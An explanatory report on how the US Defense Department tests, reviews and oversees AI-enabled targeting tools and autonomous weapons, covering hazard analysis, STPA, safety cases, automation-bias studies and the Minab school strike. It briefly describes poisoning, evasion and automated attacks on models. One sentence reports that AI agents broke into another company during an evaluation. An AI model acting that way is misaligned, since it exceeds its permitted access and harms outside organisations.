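Live-fire testers traditionally shoot at a vehicle to find out what it can survive. For AI systems, the manual extends their work to attacks on the model. Their tests must cover poisoning (tampering with training or test data), evasion (altering the scene or the input to fool the model), and attempts to learn about a system by querying it.

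The agency reports to the officials who decide whether to buy and field the system. A useful report shows where the system works and where it doesn't, with separate figures for open ground and forest.

### Monitoring after fielding

Before the system goes to the field, the programme manager must write down what will trigger new tests. The manual also requires a monitoring plan, timely detection of changes in the incoming data, and ways to switch the system off or return to an earlier version.

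Detecting such changes is easier than detecting errors. If the share of wooded scenes rises from 10 to 80 per cent, a program can detect the shift without checking whether the labels are right. If the enemy instead welds cages over its tank turrets, the pictures as a whole hardly change, and the program may raise no alarm while the tool repeatedly misses tanks. Someone has to check what was on the ground to discover these errors, and in a war there may be nobody who can do so.

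It is also unclear how many programmes will do the monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each involved with a different military AI project. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few for a reliable rate, and some of the ten were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know. Not knowing is still worrying, because if a programme leaves monitoring until the end, its contract may not provide the data.

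*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) suggests one reason for the uncertainty. It examines the Software Acquisition Pathway, the purchasing route that the department prescribes for software-intensive projects. The pathway has a planning phase, which produces documents such as a test strategy, and an execution phase, in which developers build, test and release the software in short cycles. Lugo and Davis invented an AI project and a conventional software project, broke each into steps and followed them through the planning phase. At each step they assessed whether the official documents gave explicit, partial or no support for what the project needed.

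The pathway worked well for building software in modules and for general cybersecurity. It offered little or no support for handling training data, tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain or managing a decline in performance. Supplementary guidance filled some of these gaps. Lugo and Davis conclude that the main problem is scattered guidance, because a project office has to collect AI rules from different documents and interpret them locally. They recommend adding an AI branch to the pathway and changing its standard planning documents.

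The study's list of principal documents, which dates from November 2025, omits Manual 5000.101, which covers triggers for new tests and changes in data. The gap in the rules may therefore be smaller than the study suggests. But if two researchers surveying the rules didn't list the manual, a busy project office could easily miss it too. The study can't show how often that happens, because it follows invented projects through documents instead of measuring what real offices do.

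### General-purpose models

None of the three documents gives a full procedure for testing a chatbot that helps a staff officer plan. The manual excludes generative AI, and the guidebook on AI-enabled systems leaves most of the subject to future editions. The guidebook on autonomous systems excludes decision aids that do not act physically.

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, asked companies for a tool to test AI models. As Michael Peck reported in Military Times, the unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wanted a "harness", a standard testing frame that would work with any developer's model. It had to test new models as they came out, using tasks drawn from particular missions, and define what counts as a good score. It also had to simulate failing networks, run automated attacks on the models, audit AI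 agents safely and give no vendor a built-in advantage.

The best feature of the request is that evaluators were to compare people working alone, the AI working alone and the two together, to see whether the team did better than either. If analysts alone found 70 of 100 vehicles, the model alone found 80 and the team found 75, an evaluator who compared only the analysts with the team would report an improvement. The three-way comparison would show that the team did worse than the model alone, perhaps because the analysts were overruling the model when it was right or the screen was slowing them down.

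Automated attacks are a weaker part of the plan. A harness can easily repeat a library of known attacks on every new model, which is worth doing. But passing is evidence only that the model can resist those attacks, and an enemy will look for others. Individual commands may well have tested their models in their own ways, but the request shows that the department was still looking for a common method while it fought the Iran campaign, in which Central Command used Claude.

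### Senior review of autonomous weapons

Weapons must also meet the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires realistic developmental and operational testing of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that failures are unlikely and limited in their effects. They must also show that the weapon completes an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request input from its operator. Run-time assurance can enforce this sort of rule. The passage on testing sets no figure for sufficient confidence, and the directive leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the department's research and engineering chief.

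An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The research and engineering chief joins them for the first, and the acquisition chief for the second. The process includes legal review.

Many systems never face this review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, so a targeting aid such as the vehicle tool would need testing but no senior approval, even if analysts routinely accepted every box it drew. Weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack are also exempt, as long as an operator supervises them and they target only objects, not people. The exemptions are practical, because a base under missile attack has seconds to respond. But they also make the number of reviewed weapons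 a poor guide to how much autonomy the military uses.

An approved weapon has to go back for review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers them. This is hard to judge for a learned system, because retraining can change every parameter while the algorithm, in the ordinary sense, stays the same. The test offices and the military services must monitor for changes that call for more testing, but someone still has to decide when a change is substantial.

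Outsiders can't check how well this testing works. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The department was still largely silent on the subject in the outlet's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress has begun to ask for more information, and *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed in the legal database AGORA, covers notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09.

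### The revision and the push for speed

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to issue it and required a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. A yearly review makes sense for technology that changes this fast, but the rules could change between the start of a weapon's development and its fielding.

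A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or weakened human judgement over the use of force. A commentary in Small Wars Journal (2026) said the update might relax the requirement for human judgement in some lower-risk cases. It also noted that the same memorandum requires standard test methods for high-security AI systems, so the order was not simply a retreat from testing. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions instead of a full rewrite.

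The 90 days ended on 3 September. The department does not appear to have published a new directive by then or in the next two months, though it may have issued one without publicity.

Meanwhile, on 30 September Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which prepares for a new command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that the department's portfolio manager for unmanned systems will handle developmental testing, and that a task force, which also trains and deploys units, will handle operational testing. The portfolio manager is also to try a purchasing process built around rapid testing and fielding.

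Two days earlier Hegseth had signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials must treat delay as a risk in itself, and legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Approvers are to give interim approval when tests show a low or manageable risk. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version on 10 November, so some details may have changed.

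The case for the memorandum is strong where a second safety review would duplicate the first. If the Army has tested a radar-guided gun at one desert base, the Air Force learns little by repeating the review at a similar base next door, and troops there remain exposed in the meantime. The case is weaker for a system that uses machine learning to tell drones from birds and light aircraft. Its software and stated purpose could be identical at a desert outpost and at a base beside a civilian airfield, but the desert trials might have included hardly any light aircraft. Directive 3000.09 lists a changed environment as a possible reason for a new senior review, but a supervised weapon that defends a base against drones would usually be exempt. The ordinary safety review would then be the main chance to catch the problem, and it would take place only if someone recognized the airfield as a material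 change.

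## How are unintended consequences looked for?

A performance test compares a system's outputs with the right answers, so it can miss problems that arise even when every part works as designed. Suppose the vehicle tool draws a correct box around a tank, but the video reaches the analyst 90 seconds late, which the specification for the link allows. By then the tank has driven off and a bus is standing in its place. A tester who checks the label against the frame would still mark it correct, so the accuracy score would not reflect the change.

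Engineers look for unintended harms using hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could contribute to harm. They either start from a part and ask what would happen if it failed, or start from a harm and work back to its possible causes.

### Severity, probability and control

The main US rules for this work are in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. Engineers list a system's hazards, then judge how severe the resulting mishap could be and how likely it is. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. It is Critical if, for example, it could put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal mishaps include injuries that make someone miss a day's work and losses of at least $100,000, and anything smaller is Negligible. A matrix combines severity and likelihood into a risk level.

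| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

An official must accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. If the risk is High or Serious, a representative of the system's users must also agree. The passage on acceptance does not require agreement from anyone representing civilians.

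"Improbable" generally means less than one in a million, but a programme has to write down the unit it is counting. Maven can produce 1,000 recommendations an hour, according to the official cited earlier. At that rate, a fault that occurs once in a million recommendations has a 63 per cent chance of occurring within 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous use. The fault looks improbable if engineers count per recommendation, but it is close to certain over the life of the tool, which is the period the standard uses to describe its probability levels.

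Under the standard, engineers can't rely on severity and probability alone for software, because past data can't be used to estimate how often a particular software function will fail. They combine severity with the amount of control the software has to determine how much checking the software needs. The table shows the work required when a mishap could kill someone.

| Control category | What the software does | Required work |
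|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware with no chance for a safeguard to step in | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard | Same as category 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with backups for each hazard | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety tests |
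| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information | None |

The vehicle tool's developers might put it in category 4, since an analyst makes the decision. But if a tired analyst accepts every box (an example of automation bias), the analyst is no safeguard and the tool has much more control than its category suggests. Engineers can't determine how much control the tool has in practice by reading its code. Analysing the code is also of little use for a neural network, because its behaviour comes mostly from its learned parameters. If a programme skips the required work, its manager must record the risk as High for categories 1 and 2, then either pay for the work or ask an official to accept the risk.

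The department amended the standard in September 2023. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the amendment defined civilian harm and added civilian harm mitigation to the examples of requirements that a programme should identify. The plan that prompted the amendment called for safety reviews to consider features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. Hales lists no change to the matrix, which rates an error as Catastrophic whether it kills one civilian or fifty.

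A larger revision may follow. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the department could still revise, replace or cancel it. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the amended version as current, and a May supplement to the Department of the Air Force's safety rules (2026) still refers to MIL-STD-882E.

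### Failure modes analysis

In a failure modes analysis, engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail, trace the effect on the whole system, and usually rate how serious the effect is and whether anyone would notice. For the vehicle tool, one entry might cover a video feed that freezes on its last frame. The analyst would still see a parked tank after it had left, and nothing on the screen would reveal the fault. Having identified this failure, an engineer can add a "feed frozen" warning in an afternoon.

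The method suits cameras and cables much better than it suits a learned model. An engineer can list "wrong label" as a failure mode, but that entry covers everything from tractors under trees to tanks with cages on their turrets, and it doesn't show which of these the model will get wrong. The engineer would normally consider one failure at a time, and so could easily miss combinations. The list also wouldn't include the bus in the tank's place, because no part failed.

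### STPA, worked through for a targeting tool

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. Analysts ask which commands would be dangerous and in what circumstances, instead of what might break. The Department of Defense recommends STPA in its guidebook on autonomous systems, which takes the method's four steps from a 2018 handbook by Leveson and Thomas. The example below applies those steps to an invented version of the vehicle tool that also recommends targets.

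Analysts begin by identifying the losses that would matter to anyone with a stake in the system. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes how an Army safety office does this. The office's list of stakeholders for one aviation programme included commanders, aircrew, maintenance staff and noncombatants. Analysts may miss a loss that affects only people left off the list. For the targeting tool, the losses are dead or injured civilians, dead friendly troops, and enemy vehicles that escape.

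The analysts then name the hazards that could lead to those losses:

- A civilian or friendly vehicle is on the list of targets.
- The list gives an out-of-date position.
- A dangerous enemy vehicle is missing from the list.

Next, they draw the control loop. The tool sends a recommendation to an analyst, who confirms or rejects it. A commander approves the strike, and an aircrew carries it out. Drone video then goes back to the tool, and damage reports go back to the commander. The drawing already shows a gap, because the damage reports never reach the tool. Mutuel reports that a real STPA, on Army aircraft and the drones they launch, also found missing interfaces.

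In the third step, the analysts go through four ways a command can be unsafe, and in the fourth they look for possible causes of each. The command here is "recommend this vehicle". In all four scenarios below, the model labels every vehicle correctly.

*The tool does not recommend a vehicle when it should.* Suppose a rocket launcher is preparing to fire on friendly troops, and the screen shows only the 20 vehicles that the model identified with the highest confidence. A column of easily recognized trucks fills all 20 places, so the launcher, ranked twenty-first, does not appear. Developers could rank vehicles by threat as well as by the model's confidence, and show how many are off the screen. Testers would then need crowded scenes, which they might otherwise avoid because they are tedious to label.

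*The tool recommends a vehicle as a target when it should not.* An allied militia is driving a captured enemy tank, and the tool recommends it as a target because its map of friendly positions shows only the army's own vehicles. The remedy is to add allied positions to the map and to block recommendations in any area where those positions are out of date. A field trial could include an allied unit in captured vehicles.

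*The recommendation comes at the wrong time.* The bus is an example of this. A tank moving at 36 kilometres an hour covers 10 metres a second, so a 90-second delay puts it 900 metres from the position shown. If the aircrew need its position to within 50 metres, the recommendation is valid for only 5 seconds. Developers can timestamp each box with the time the camera captured the image and make the box disappear when it expires. Testers can deliberately slow the video link to check that expired boxes disappear.

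*The recommendation lasts too long.* An aircraft destroys a tank and villagers run to help the crew, but the tool still classifies the wreck as a tank and recommends striking it again. This scenario arises because the loop doesn't return damage reports to the tool, so developers would add them and require a new decision from the commander before anyone could strike the same place again. An exercise could test whether staff notice rescuers who arrive ten minutes after a simulated strike.

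Telling analysts to be careful would be a cheaper but weaker response to all four. The Defense Department's safety standard ranks procedures and training as the least effective kind of remedy, below warnings, engineered safeguards and design changes. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone where a mishap could be Catastrophic or Critical.

The best evidence that the Department of Defense's guidebook gives for STPA is a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. Before the test flights, a team of experts applied STPA and found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. For example, the procedure for handing control between the human and the software was ambiguous in some cases. The study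 covered one aircraft and had no comparison group, so another careful review might have found many of the same issues. The count also depends on what the team called a separate issue. Still, the 49 changes suggest that the people about to fly the aircraft took the findings seriously.

STPA doesn't produce a probability, so a team that needs to place a hazard in a risk matrix must estimate its probability another way. The quality of the results also depends on the team's skill. Mutuel sees such methods as a way forward for AI but "not a complete solution".

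The case study analysed the hazards of a test. Testers often have to fly an autonomous system before anyone fully understands its risks. The Defense Department's standard uses the term "event risk" for the risk of a particular version of a system during a particular trial or demonstration. A test needs its own hazard analysis because it can affect outside organisations, as some AI evaluations did in 2026. According to the evaluation group METR, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during one evaluation that July.

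### Joining the findings into a safety case

The team then organizes its scenarios, design changes and test results into a safety case, which consists of claims, the evidence for each claim, and arguments for why that evidence is good enough.

For the late video, the team could claim that an analyst never acts on a moving vehicle's position when it is more than 5 seconds old. They would argue that the expiry rule is ordinary code that applies to every box, whatever the model does. As evidence, they would offer a mathematical proof of that code and 300 trials with a slowed link, all of which passed.

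A "defeater" is a reason why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is sound. For example, the drone's clock might be wrong, which would make the box expire at the wrong moment. The team can address this by checking the clock against a second source. Analysts might also copy coordinates onto a whiteboard, where they would not expire. Software changes can't address that defeater, so the team would have to watch analysts at work, and might have to narrow its claim to what the screen shows. Other defeaters could undermine the whole case, for example if the trials used last month's model or the team missed a hazard.

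It is hard to say how much confidence a finished case deserves. Suppose it contains 40 claims and the team is 95 per cent sure of each. The chance that all 40 are true is only 13 per cent (0.95⁴⁰) if the doubts are independent, but 95 per cent if every claim depends on the same doubt. The Department of Defense lists calculating overall confidence among the method's difficulties, along with the time and money that a full case takes. An official who has to approve a system would probably learn more from the case's five weakest claims than from one overall figure.

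Published attempts to write such cases for defence AI include templates and frameworks, such as the framework from Kapusta and colleagues described earlier. The guidebook takes its sample diagram from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield and colleagues, 2021) and recommends a process called AMLAS for systems with machine-learning components. These all show how to set out an argument, but each project has to supply its own evidence. A completed case for a fielded weapon would list the weapon's known weaknesses, so a military has good reason to keep it secret. If it does, outsiders can't check whether the team answered the defeaters honestly.

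### Effects beyond a single system

There are few accepted methods for finding harm that involves more than one system or more than one strike. The 2012 text of the Defense Department's standard describes 25 tasks that a contract can require. One is a hazard analysis for a "system of systems", which could cover a drone, a targeting tool and a strike planner that one military has connected. None is devoted to the effects of faster decisions or to civilian harm that accumulates across strikes, and Hales mentions no new task in the 2023 amendment.

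For connected systems on the same side, analysts can also use extensions of STPA for teams of controllers, which the Department of Defense lists as further guidance. They first have to decide where the system ends. Mutuel raises this problem for an Army controller for robots, whose surroundings include operators, friendly forces, noncombatants and threats. If analysts draw the boundary around the controller alone, they will miss whatever the robots do to each other, but they may never finish if they include everything.

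Autonomous systems on opposing sides are harder to check for unintended consequences, because neither side can examine the other's. For example, two armies might patrol a border with drones. Army A's software launches an average of 1.5 drones for every drone it detects, and army B's launches 0.8. Testers in army B would expect their software to calm a confrontation, since it launches fewer drones than it detects. But each full exchange multiplies the number of drones by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so after ten exchanges there are about six times as many. Whether the numbers grow depends on the product of the two responses, and each army knows only its own. Testers in army B could run simulations with a range of guesses about army A, but they could not confirm which guess was right before a crisis.

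Faster decisions can cause harm even when they are as sound as slower ones given the information available at the time. Suppose a staff used to take 20 minutes to approve a strike on a convoy and now takes 2. In the tenth minute, a liaison officer calls to say that the convoy is a wedding party. Under the old process, the staff would have learned this in time. The faster decision would still pass a test that judges it only by what the staff knew when they made it. Testers could run the same exercise at both speeds, with important information arriving late, and count how many strikes that information would have stopped. This would be a reasonable experiment, but it isn't yet a standard method with an agreed pass mark.

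The risk matrix is especially poor at capturing accumulated civilian harm. A strike that accidentally destroys an $80,000 transformer and injures nobody counts as Negligible. Thirty such strikes could cut the power to a city's water pumps, even if each was correctly assessed. The definition added in 2023 covers, as far as practicable, the services civilian life depends on, so analysts have grounds to consider the pumps. But they would also need a running total of the damage across units and weeks, and someone with the authority to stop the thirtieth strike because of the previous twenty-nine, and a safety review of one weapon before fielding can't provide either.

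### Can analysts find what they can't imagine?

The critics are right that all of these methods depend on people thinking of what could go wrong. STPA has them ask four questions about every command in the loop, but it can't prompt them about a command missing from the diagram. If the diagram had contained only software, nobody would have asked about the whiteboard. Finding 50 more issues in an aircraft that had passed its mandatory reviews also doesn't show how many were left.

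Teams can roughly estimate how many hazards they have missed by using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. Two teams analyse the same system separately. If one finds 50 hazards, the other finds 40 and 25 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50 × 40 / 25 = 80. Together the teams have found 65, so about 15 remain. The estimate assumes that the two teams' finds are independent. Teams with the same training tend to find the same hazards, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out hazards that neither team could have imagined.

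Red-teaming brings in people who want the system to fail, but it still relies on their imagination. The Department of Defense warns that the red team's assumptions may not match what a real enemy does. Computers can help by generating thousands of random scenes with odd combinations of light, terrain and sensor noise. But someone has to choose what varies, and a program that varies the fog will never produce a caged turret unless a programmer has modelled one.

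Exercises better reveal what people do with a system, because soldiers improvise in ways that no designer would list in advance. For example, an analyst who is short of time will turn to a whiteboard. But exercises reveal much less about how civilians will react, because the civilians in them follow a script or are absent.

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody foresaw, but usually only after someone has been hurt. According to Hales, the Pentagon's 2022 action plan on civilian harm included a standard system for reporting and investigating such harm. The value of such a system depends on how many incidents are reported. If one harmful error in ten is reported, the first report will come, on average, with the tenth error. Several more errors may occur before anyone sees a pattern and connects it to the software.

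Monitoring after fielding can catch some errors earlier, and the Department of Defense also recommends red-teaming fielded autonomous systems. For a targeting tool, the recommendations that analysts reject may be the most useful record to monitor. Each is a possible near miss, and a cluster in one district could reveal a hazard before anyone dies from it. However, there will be no rejections to monitor if analysts accept every recommendation.

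## Does human oversight catch the system's mistakes?

Rejected recommendations can reveal a hazard only if reviewers recognize bad recommendations and feel free to reject them. The Defense Department relies heavily on reviewers doing both. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions."

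Human review protects people only to the extent that the reviewer would refuse a wrong recommendation. To do that, the reviewer needs enough time to check it, information from a source other than the tool, the skill to interpret that information, and the authority to refuse. Testers can measure all of these by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer approves.

### Planting errors

Time is the easiest to test. Suppose five analysts review 400 recommendations from the vehicle tool, 20 of which testers have deliberately made wrong. The analysts then repeat the exercise at higher speeds with fresh recommendations. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

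| Recommendations per analyst per hour | Wrong ones caught, of 20 | Correct ones refused, of 380 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 15 |
| 30 | 13 | 12 |
| 60 | 5 | 6 |

Testers need the last column because an analyst who refused everything would catch all 20 errors but be useless. Twenty errors are also too few for a firm estimate, since catching 13 is consistent with a true catch rate from 41 to 85 per cent. Fatigue also complicates the comparison, because the slowest version fills an eight-hour shift while the fastest takes 80 minutes. Testers should therefore also run the fast version with analysts who have already worked for seven hours.

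Deciding how often to plant an error is harder. If the real tool is wrong once in 500 recommendations, analysts who see an error in one of every 20 will probably be more alert in the test than in a war. But at the realistic rate, testers would need 10,000 recommendations to include 20 errors.

To measure how much independent information helps analysts catch mistakes, testers can plant errors that only a second source, such as recent satellite images, would reveal. Half the analysts get that source and half get only the tool's screen. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Analysts with the second source might catch 80 per cent of the errors and miss 10, while analysts who see only the blurred frame that misled the tool might catch 20 per cent and miss 40.

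Testers can measure analysts' skill by having them label vehicles without the tool. Analysts who can't themselves tell a tank from a tractor under trees are unlikely to correct a tool that confuses the two.

Authority is the hardest to measure, because people may approve a strike they have doubts about. Testers can ask analysts to record their doubts privately, then compare those doubts with the recommendations the analysts refused. If analysts doubted 30 recommendations but refused only 12 of them, they approved 18 despite their doubts. Repeating the exercise with a commander who presses for speed would show how many more doubtful recommendations they approve under pressure. Testers should also record how many refusals a senior officer overruled.

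### How many minutes does each target get?

The time available to review each target, in minutes, is 60 times the number of reviewers on duty, divided by the number of targets per hour. Kane and Chaudhry report about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran and 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of 342 a day. They also cite a book on Project Maven for a peak rate of 5,000 targets in a day. The table assumes ten reviewers on duty around the clock, which is an invented number.

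| Targets per day | Targets per hour | Approvals per reviewer per hour | Minutes per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 | 14 | 1.4 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 4.2 | 14 |
| 5,000 | 208 | 21 | 2.9 |

If two people have to check each target, these times halve. The first row is only a rough guide, because one target can take several strikes.

A planner can also run this calculation in reverse before a war to find out whether the promised review is possible. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, human reviewers would have looked over a preselected target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. To finish in 48 hours, a command would need 11 reviewers on duty at all times, or 33 people working eight-hour shifts.

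### What have experiments found?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Two related experiments measured how people respond to a machine's advice in a simple military task. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten harder rounds, with some features hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each picture.

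In most of these rounds, a supposed teammate then gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment on about 9,000 adults in nine countries. They estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The figure was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Their explanation is that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it, while people who know more are aware of its limits.

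However, changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, because much of the advice was right. Participants identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures correctly, or 53 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People who do little better than guessing have good reason to take advice from a supposedly well-tested system. The curve is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of who fails to catch its errors.

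In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) came closer to measuring missed errors. In May 2025 they gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice by looking carefully.

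When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap. The paper's raw figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower because they include rounds with correct advice in the total. The difference between the groups is substantial, but military training may not be the cause. The civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets also had more experience of AI and may have differed in other ways.

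The cadets also changed their answers more often when the teammate was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it wasn't (4.6 per cent), while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Trusting tested systems more would be sensible in ordinary life, but officers who do so will depend on testers to report honestly.

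The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and concludes that the cadets were no less averse to algorithms than the civilians. The 45 per cent figure looks far too high. Only about half the rounds had correct advice, so the cadets would have had to reject it roughly nine times in ten. They got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, so in many of the rounds with correct advice they had probably already given the correct answer and had no reason to change it.

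### What can volunteers show about trained crews?

Surveys like these can show whether changing the wording or source affects people's decisions, because the researchers assign the conditions at random. They are much less useful for estimating how many errors a real crew would miss. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit and typically finished in 12 minutes. They had no commander waiting for an answer, and no lives depended on their decisions.

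The experiments also couldn't measure what happens when a system fails to flag something. An analyst using the vehicle tool might accept a false box, but might also stop looking for tanks that have no box. Participants couldn't make the second mistake because they always gave their own answer before they saw any advice.

Real crews could do better than the volunteers because they have more practice, but they could also do worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A crew whose tool has been right for months may have stopped checking it. An army could test this by running the planted-error exercise with its own analysts after they have used the tool for six months.

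Neither experiment used advice from a language model, which can also give reasons for its answer. Kane and Chaudhry worry that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates will lead operators to defer to the model too much. This is plausible, but they support it with general research on automation bias and a benchmark of models' factual errors, which doesn't measure whether people believe those errors. Testers could show analysts the same wrong recommendations as plain boxes on a map and as fluent paragraphs, then compare how often analysts catch the errors in each format.

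### The Patriot losses and Lavender

Two friendly-fire accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people in 2003. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They describe a combination of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. Units routinely defaulted to the automated settings, which made the accidents more likely.

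This account applies to automated systems with or without machine learning. When a system acts by default, operators have to intervene to stop a mistake, and a few seconds of hesitation may be enough to let the mistake happen. Testers who want to know which mistakes operators will catch should therefore test the system in the mode that units normally use, even if the manual recommends another.

People can also cause deaths by rejecting a system's output when it is correct. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

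The facts about Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, are more disputed. Kahn and colleagues write that Israel used it and another system, Gospel, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. The first reports alleged that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. The Israeli army has rejected that account, and Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, also think it was probably wrong. They believe the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

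If they are right, testing only the reviewers could miss the main risk. For example, commanders might accept as a target anyone whom a system rates as at least 90 per cent likely to be a combatant. If the ratings are accurate, about 100 of every 1,000 people rated at exactly 90 per cent would not be combatants. Reviewers who approved all 1,000 would be applying the rule correctly, so a test of their work would find no errors. Testers would also have to examine the threshold.

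### Maven in the campaign against Iran

US officials have spoken openly about using Maven for targeting. Lyngaas describes a video in which the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer showed how Maven moves possible targets into a workflow for commanders. Staff previously did this work by hand across eight or nine systems.

Claude's role is less well documented. Lyngaas cites multiple unnamed sources who said that tools such as Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets. At the time, the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use. These reports are fairly good evidence that Central Command used Claude, but they do not show what Claude contributed to any particular strike.

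According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), people involved in an internal Pentagon review said that staff in past conflicts had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. This is dangerous if commanders use the saved time to add more targets without adding reviewers, but it need not be if staff use that time to check the targets.

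### What have inquiries found about the Minab school?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Lyngaas cites Iranian state media as reporting at least 168 children killed.

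The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September. However, weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that some personnel knew within hours that the US was responsible.

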